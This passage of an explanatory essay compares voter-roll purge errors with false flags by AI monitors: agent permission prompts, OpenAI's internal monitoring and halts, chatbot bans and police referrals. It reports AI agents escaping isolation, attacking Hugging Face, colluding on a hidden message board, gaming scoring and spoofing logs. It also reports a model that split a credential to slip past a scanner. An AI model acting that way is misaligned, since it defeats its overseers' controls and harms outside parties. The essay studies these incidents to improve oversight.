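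Frequent permission requests also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. False flags can therefore lead to missed dangerous actions. Suppose a monitor catches 89% of dangerous actions, but its false flags lead users to turn it off in a quarter of sessions. If dangerous actions are equally common in every session, it will catch only 67% of them, fewer than a monitor that catches 80% and stays on in every session.

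Auto mode may have reduced harm in real use, but the evidence is less direct. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, agents had taken seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People who choose auto mode may give their agents different work, which could explain part of the difference.

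### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that over five months an OpenAI monitor examined tens of millions of work sessions by these agents. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to safety and security staff. Many of those alerts came from employees deliberately testing the monitor. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which is meant for rare behaviour such as coherent scheming against the company.

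If the total was 20 million sessions, about one in 20,000 produced a moderate alert, so reviewers had a manageable amount of work. But the number of alerts doesn't measure how many were correct, nor do the deliberate tests measure how often agents misbehave on their own. The monitor also flagged every incident that employees had separately reported, which is encouraging. Employees report only what they notice, however, and both they and the monitor may miss subtle misconduct.

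A new model can quickly make old figures obsolete. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models generally gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, staff told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions called for posting them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment, then posted the results on GitHub.

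This affects the monitor's base rate. If a new model attempted dangerous actions in one action per 1,000, instead of the old model's one per 10,000, the precision of a monitor with the error rates of Anthropic's classifier would rise from 2% to 17%. Staff who had learned to dismiss its flags would then dismiss many more real cases. The detection rate may also change, because a new model can misbehave in ways the developer has never tested for. Developers would therefore need to measure both rates again with each new model. An election office can rely on its old estimates for longer, because the share of Americans who move each year changes much more slowly.

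OpenAI also found that checking actions one at a time wasn't enough. A scanner blocked the same model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together later. Each step looked acceptable alone. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions. This monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the flag was a mistake.

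To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran the model in a small set of situations where it had misbehaved before. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be minor. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model could reach on its machine, but it timed out before running. When developers estimate the harm that misses can do, they should count a miss as serious if only luck prevented the damage.

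### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced its models' safeguards to test their hacking ability. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems.

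Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' records at OpenAI. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents took less than four hours to find a way to cheat on every task in the hacking test. They then spent days working together to make the scoring software accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

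An early pause would have done little harm by comparison. If OpenAI had stopped every agent that used the board, it would have stopped about 500 that never joined the attack. As evidence of joining, the flag would have been wrong about 42% of the time. That error rate would be unacceptable for cancelling voter registrations, but mistakenly pausing an agent in a test only interrupts the test. All 1,200 agents had also broken their isolation by using the board, which was reason enough to pause them and investigate.

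Reviewers also can't assume that an agent's records are genuine. The investigators found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. Voter records contain many errors, but voters usually can't edit the state's files to hide a move. Agents can sometimes alter their own records, so their monitors need records that the agents can't change, such as network traffic logged on a separate machine.

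OpenAI acknowledged in August that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all training and testing that involves tools and models at or above a certain capability. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, followed by a human response. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough checks. A task can contain so many tokens that even a tiny false alarm rate in the first layer would make the system unusable if each flag stopped the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

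OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. During research, the company relies on isolated environments. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that models now train without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Stopping the job without human review is reasonable because a connection from a system that should have none is strong evidence of a failure, whatever the model was doing.

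For other cases, staff can order a halt through Control Room, and the halt takes effect within 35 seconds. OpenAI built Control Room to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it fails itself. Stopping the models by default is sensible when missing a problem could have grave consequences, but it means one technical fault could stop every connected job at once.

The 35-second halt is a small part of the total response time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something concerning. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false flag, so the whole process could take about an hour. If the agents in July had posted their 70,000 messages evenly over the week the investigators studied, they would have exchanged more than 400 in that hour. Stopping them after an hour is still far better than letting them continue for days, but the company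 would gain much more by speeding up detection and review than by shortening the halt.

### How far the comparison with voters holds

The cost threshold from voter rolls also applies to agents, but a wrong flag usually does much less harm. An agent in a test has no right comparable to a voter's right to stay registered, and its developer can usually resume the work. Developers can therefore act on flags that would justify only a letter to a voter. The following table applies the threshold to agents by inference.

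| Action | Cost if the flag is wrong | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Block one command | Usually a short retry | Weak evidence, if the command could do lasting damage |
| Ask the user | An interruption, and less attention to later questions | A real doubt that the user can settle |
| Pause the session | Idle time until someone reviews it | Moderate evidence, or weak evidence of a severe danger |
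| End the job | Lost or half-finished work | Strong evidence, or a danger that a pause would not contain |
| Withdraw the model | Work stops for everyone using it | Serious failures that other copies are likely to repeat |

Pausing an agent can cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's appointments to a new system, and a monitor halts it after it has deleted the old entries but before it has written the new ones. The patients may then have no appointments, because stopping the model's output doesn't undo commands it has already issued. Developers can reduce this risk by having agents save their progress and keep the old data until the new data is complete. A monitor could also let the agent finish its current step before pausing it, unless that step is the danger.

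Copies of a model also share errors in a way that voters don't. Suppose a company has 1,000 copies doing similar work, and its monitor has a 0.1% chance each day of wrongly flagging each one. If the errors are independent, the company will lose about one copy's work a day. If they all come from the same harmless command, the monitor may flag no copies for years and then stop all 1,000 at once. The average is the same, but the second pattern could shut down a service. The monitor can also miss the same problem in many copies, and if it is built from the same model as the agent, it may share the agent's blind spots. This is a reason to include checks that use different models or different evidence.

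It is easier to ask an agent's user for confirmation than to ask a voter. Most of the people Wisconsin wrongly listed as having moved never answered its postcard, while a Claude Code user is often at the screen. But users can consent only to risks that are theirs to take. They may let an agent delete their own files, but not a colleague's job on a shared cluster, and no OpenAI employee could have authorised an attack on Hugging Face. When an action would harm outsiders, a developer needs a reviewer who doesn't depend on the task being finished.

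Correcting a false flag too broadly can remove useful checks. A user whose harmless script keeps getting blocked may add a rule that allows every script in that programming language, which also ends the checks on the commands most able to cause damage. Anthropic therefore ignores such broad rules in auto mode and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a tool that tidies code. Similarly, an election office that learned that a car at Lake Road belonged to a holiday home would record that for the one voter and keep checking everyone else's cars.

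## Monitors that ban, restrict or report users

If a monitor stops an AI agent by mistake, the agent can usually resume its work. But a user whom a company wrongly bans may lose years of saved conversations, and one it wrongly reports to the police may be arrested. In that respect, wrongly flagging a user is more like wrongly flagging a voter than wrongly stopping an agent. However, companies have a much stronger reason than election officials to act on weak evidence, because a few of the users they leave alone go on to kill people.

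### What follows a flag

The mildest response is to refuse a request. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company runs several classifiers on a conversation at once, each a version of its Claude model instructed or trained to recognise one kind of violation. Some flagged requests go to a weaker model instead. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, users could continue with the older Sonnet 4 if its classifiers for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons flagged their conversations. In early 2026 OpenAI began diverting requests made to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to the older GPT-5.2 if they looked like dangerous hacking.

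On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced further steps for conversations about violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contain warning signs. It will also give users of all ages less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats.

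Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists very different reasons for a ban: repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service, and opening an account from a country it doesn't serve. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

Before OpenAI contacts the police, staff investigate the case further and assess the risk using structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. This is a third check, after those by the software and the first reviewer.

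### Ten million conversations

Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot, and one in 10,000 is abusive. A monitor catches 95% of the 1,000 abusive conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,000. It flags 950 abusive conversations and about 10,000 others, so about 9% of its flags are correct.

If the company wanted 90% precision, it could accept only one false flag for every nine correct ones, or about 106 false flags in total. The false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 95,000.

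Human review is the other way to raise precision, but it takes a lot of people. If the 10 million conversations took place in one day and each flag took ten minutes to review, the company would need about 228 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Suppose they cleared 95% of the false flags and 5% of the correct ones. About 900 correct flags and 500 false ones would remain, for a precision of 64%. To reach 90% precision, the reviewers would have to clear 99% of the false flags.

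Whether this monitor is good enough depends on what the company does with its flags. Ten thousand mistaken refusals would affect one conversation in 1,000, and most of those users could rephrase the question, but even 500 mistaken bans would be a serious failure.

### What the ban and appeal figures show

Anthropic publishes more about its bans than most companies do. The figures below come from successive editions of its transparency page, including *Platform Security* (2025). The campaign site No AI Lockout collects the appeal figures for late 2025 on its *Public Data* page.

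| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes in 2026, or it may have become more willing to admit them. Some successful appeals may also concern bans from the previous period. In August 2025, Anthropic's description of the bans it counted mentioned only violations of its usage policy, but by January 2026 it also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. A large sweep of accounts from unsupported countries could explain much of the increase, but the published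 totals don't separate these bans from bans for planning violence.

If every reversal was correct, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026, or 0.4% of those it banned. If bans were wrong as often among people who didn't appeal as among those who did, the number would be about 1.2 million. Neither figure is a good estimate because, as with voters, the results of appeals depend on the appeals process as much as on the monitor. Innocent users also probably have more reason to appeal than a spammer with 500 accounts.

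OpenAI publishes less on this question. Its *Trust & transparency* gives no worldwide totals for bans, appeals or reversals. It does list 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation that OpenAI made in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. OpenAI's European figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's bans, because OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions and may record several actions against one piece of content, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

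OpenAI also made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't give the number of arrests or charges, the countries involved or a figure for any earlier quarter. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so it referred at most about one in a million. That rate suggests restraint, but we can't tell from it how many of the people referred were dangerous. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing error rates.

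### Tumbler Ridge

The strongest case for acting on weaker evidence comes from a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 before committing suicide. OpenAI had flagged and banned the attacker's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

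Monitoring software detected the attacker's account in June 2025, and a human reviewer then considered both a ban and a police referral, according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from OpenAI's vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewer found a violation but no "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral. OpenAI banned the account. After the police named the attacker, the company discovered that the same person had used a second account, which its system for catching repeat violators had not found.

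OpenAI previously considered a referral when reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as Futurism reported. The company still looks for an imminent and credible risk, but its reviewers may now find one even if the user hasn't discussed a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of second accounts and periodic checks of its software's thresholds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

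Some of these changes came before the shooting. OpenAI had begun revising its criteria "several months" before the letter of 26 February, yet nobody referred the old account. New criteria help with old cases only if somebody applies them to those cases, and OpenAI doesn't mention any such review in the letter.

How far should one terrible case lower the threshold? The cost threshold for voter rolls needs one addition here: e, the chance that telling the police prevents the attack. If p is the probability that a flagged person will attack, H the harm of the attack and C the cost of a mistaken referral, a referral is worthwhile when:

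p × e × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose that for every future attacker, 1,000 other people write things that look equally alarming. If an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a mistaken referral, telling the police about all 1,001 people is justified only if the police would then prevent more than one in ten of the attacks. The case for referral is very strong if they would prevent half, but it may fail if they would visit, find nothing illegal and leave.

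Nobody has published good estimates of these numbers. Working backwards from the attacker shows that a looser rule would have caught him or her, but not how many other people it would have caught. OpenAI could find out by applying the new criteria to a random sample of accounts it banned for violence in 2025 and counting the extra referrals. The police could then report what they found. They may have evidence that a company lacks, such as earlier visits to a home or a record of guns there, so e and p could both be higher than OpenAI's reviewers would guess.

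Mistaken referrals also affect people who are never referred, because someone with frightening thoughts may stop discussing them with a chatbot and lose any encouragement it would have given to seek help. The looser criteria would also make a call to the police about Owen Reyes, the invented emergency planner, more likely, because the lack of a date or named target in his messages would no longer be enough to rule one out.

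Milder action, such as refusing a request, also deserved more attention. Follman (2026), in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, investigated the attacker's conversations. According to Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, ChatGPT allegedly explained how to assemble and use 3D-printed weapon accessories and joined in graphic violent fantasies during the months before the attack. If that is right, the chatbot should have refused long before anyone had enough evidence to call the police, because a refusal does very little harm to an innocent person.

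Outsiders can't yet fully judge the June 2025 decision. In July, British Columbia was considering legal action against OpenAI (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). Its attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). OpenAI is contesting the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

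### When a company calls the police

In a Florida case, a referral worked much as intended. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May 2026 federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff. Deputies visited the woman, who had kept screenshots of his harassment and threats. He pleaded guilty in August to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which retells a USA Today story. The referral led the police to independent evidence, so the prosecution didn't have to depend on his messages to ChatGPT.

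In a less clear case in Brazil, OpenAI passed on the messages of a farmer whom the authorities accused of planning to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before a conditional release. According to Rijo, the farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over only his side of the conversation. An officer in the Florida case also received only the user's messages. The missing replies could matter a great deal, because "I would use the back door" may be a threat or an answer to a chatbot that had asked how a character in a story gets into the house.

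The best-known wrongful report, which Kashmir Hill described in The New York Times in August 2022, predates today's chatbots. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the photographs to his Google account, Google's software flagged them as child sexual abuse, and the company closed the account and reported him. He lost his email, contacts, phone number and years of family photographs. The police obtained his data, investigated and decided that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account.

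Google had people check such flags. They saw the photographs but not the nurse's request, and a company official told Hill that the reviewers hadn't noticed a rash or redness. The detective had more evidence and reached the right conclusion, but he couldn't contact the father to tell him because Google's ban had disabled the father's phone number and email address.

Google's flag came from a classifier that looks for new abuse images. Matching photographs against a database of known abuse images would not have caused this mistake, since nobody had seen these photographs before. Anthropic now reports the two methods separately. In the first half of 2026, 12,614 of its 15,079 child safety reports came from matching and 2,018 from a classifier. A classifier can find victims who are not in any database, so abandoning it would leave some children unprotected, but its flags need closer review than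 database matches do, and a separate error rate.

### Who is most likely to be wrongly flagged

Biologists, security researchers and crime novelists often write messages that look like preparation for a crime. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), Anthropic's first published test of its weapons classifiers, found that they raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. By September 2025 Anthropic had cut false flags tenfold. A tenth of that increase would still be 3,800 extra refusals in every 10 million conversations, and these must fall disproportionately on people who work with pathogens or toxins. OpenAI warned security professionals that it might send their requests to a weaker model by mistake, and let them regain access by verifying their identity.

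These acknowledgements from the companies show that such mistakes happen, but not how often a working virologist or penetration tester (someone paid to find weaknesses in a client's computers) loses access. No major AI company appears to publish false alarm rates by occupation, so the claim that these groups bear most of the errors is based on how classifiers work and on individual complaints.

Rules that punish repeated flags make such differences much larger. Suppose a company pauses any account with three flags in 200 conversations. An ordinary user with a 0.1% false alarm rate per conversation has about a 0.1% chance of a pause. A thriller writer with a 2% rate has a 76% chance. The writer's false alarm rate is only 20 times as high, but the chance of a pause is more than 600 times as high. The writer's three flags have a single innocent cause, as Marta Silva's two outdated records did,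 so together they are weaker evidence than they seem.

Language and dialect can have a similar effect. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. A 2022 review that Meta commissioned from the consultancy BSR found that Facebook and Instagram had wrongly removed Arabic posts more often than Hebrew ones, relative to the number of users. The reviewers suspected that Meta's software was less accurate on Palestinian Arabic. Both studies concern social media, and today's models handle many languages far better than those classifiers did. But a company still can't assume that an error rate it measured in English will be the same in another language, such as Amharic.

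Age prediction affects many more people. OpenAI uses account details and behaviour to estimate whether a user is under 18, and began a worldwide rollout of ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. Both the age prediction and the automated protections have limits, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) and Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). An adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager gets filtered content and, under the October changes, less practical information about weapons, even if their chats show no sign of violent intent.

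Some of these mistakes result from deliberate policy. Altman wrote in September 2025 that when in doubt, OpenAI would treat a user as under 18. A company that would rather restrict an adult than expose a child will restrict many adults. If it checked 100 million adults with a false alarm rate of 1%, it would restrict a million of them. If it also checked 10 million teenagers and recognised 90% of them, its precision would be 90%, because teenagers are much more common than people planning attacks. That could be a reasonable trade-off, since the restrictions are mild and an adult can remove them by proving their age with a selfie or identity document. But some adults have no suitable document, or don't want to give one to an AI company. OpenAI hasn't promised to publish the error rate, so the public can't tell how many adults remain restricted for these reasons.

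### Rights in the European Union and elsewhere

The EU's *Digital Services Act* gives users of some online services the right to be told why they were restricted and to complain about it. The Act's duties depend on the type of service, as its outline shows, and it is still unsettled which of them apply to chatbots.

| Type of service | Main duties towards a restricted user |
|---|---|
| Any intermediary | Explain its moderation rules and apply them diligently, objectively and proportionately (Article 14) |
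| Hosting service, which stores users' content | Also give the user specific reasons for a restriction (Article 17) |
| Online platform, which also spreads content to the public | Also provide an internal complaints system and accept outside dispute bodies (Articles 20 and 21) |

legalblog.ie's *Transparency & Safe Environment* reproduces the Article 14 rule that companies must describe their use of algorithms and human review in plain language. Under Article 21, a user can take a dispute to any certified body, even if the company's own complaints process has failed to resolve it, as the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* sets out.

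On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. It had 159.1 million search users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. From January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service creates, submit to independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the status of the chat function is still unsettled. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, the Commission called ChatGPT "a hybrid service".

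Someone who has just lost an account will probably care more about the table above than about audits, but the search engine designation doesn't by itself give them the rights in the table's last two rows. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores what users type, and also resembles a platform because users can publish custom versions of it. A court might agree that ChatGPT is a hosting service and still find that a private chat isn't a platform. OpenAI says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20 but doesn't list them, and Anthropic considers only some aspects of Claude.ai to be within the law's scope.

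Whether a chatbot is classified as a hosting service also matters for police reports. Article 18 requires a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly when it suspects that a crime threatening someone's life or safety is likely. The wording doesn't require the danger to be imminent, so if a chatbot is a hosting service, EU law may require a company to report people it wouldn't report under its own policy.

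The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to chatbots regardless of what kind of service they are. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Losing an account that a freelancer needs for work might be significant enough, though losing a hobby account may not be. If the law allows such a decision because of a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

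A company can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone click "approve" on automated decisions. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found that Uber's human review of decisions to dismiss drivers was little more than symbolic. In 2024 another Amsterdam court ruled against X, formerly Twitter, which had hidden the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, after its software wrongly linked a post to child sexual exploitation. The court held that Article 22 covered the restriction. If Owen lived in the EU, Article 22 probably wouldn't apply to the decision about him, because a reviewer read the conversation. A right to reasons under the Digital Services Act could help him more.

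In the United States, no general federal law requires a private AI company to explain a ban or hear an appeal, so users mostly depend on the company's terms and whatever process it offers. Britain still has its own version of the GDPR, although it loosened the rules on automated decisions in 2025. Quebec lets people present their case to a human when a business uses only software to make a decision about them. Anthropic lets any banned user appeal through a form. It also lets people banned under its usage policy log in to export their data, an option that would have spared the San Francisco father much of his loss.

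### The evidence each action should require

The voter cases suggest writing down the claim behind each action, then deciding how much evidence to require based on the harm a mistake would do. The following standards are inferences from the voter cases, and no one has tested them on AI users.

| Action | Claim it depends on | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse or answer cautiously | The answer could help someone do serious harm | The request and its context |
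| Switch to a weaker model | The stronger model adds danger on this subject | A classifier flag, plus a way for verified professionals to return |
| Apply teenage limits | The user is probably under 18 | A prediction with known error rates for adults and minors, plus an easy way to prove age |
| Pause the account | Waiting for a review could allow harm | Strong signs of danger and a deadline for the review |
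| Ban the account | The user seriously or knowingly broke a particular rule | A reviewer's finding based on the full conversation, and the user's answer unless delay is dangerous |
| Report to the police | This person may seriously hurt someone | Signs of real intent or preparation, both sides of the conversation, and reason to think the account holder wrote it |

The last requirement guards against impostors. Futurism raised the possibility that someone could impersonate an enemy, type threats into ChatGPT and wait for the police to raid the enemy's home. Checking whether the threats fit the account's earlier use, location and payment details would make this harder. The check would take little time compared with a police investigation, though in an emergency the company could call the police first and continue checking afterward.

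Asking the user is the easiest way to improve many of these decisions. Before closing Owen's account, the company could have told him that his questions appeared to concern an attack and asked what they were for. Someone planning an attack could lie, so Owen's answer alone shouldn't clear him, but a reviewer could verify a drill plan on county letterhead. If he didn't reply, that would prove little, as with Wisconsin's postcards.

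Telling users why a company acted against them is riskier than telling voters why they were removed from the rolls. A state loses nothing by telling Ruth Palmer which change-of-address form led to her removal, but a company that explains exactly which words trigger its classifier teaches abusers to avoid them, and warning a suspected attacker could endanger the victim. The company can usually tell a user which rule it applied, and to which conversation, without revealing how it detected the conversation. If it has called the police, it can delay the notice until they say it is safe to send.

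A company that reverses a ban should correct any police report it made and review the user's other accounts, which it may also have closed. If the detective in San Francisco could have sent his finding directly to a Google reviewer with the power to restore the account, the father might have got his photographs back.
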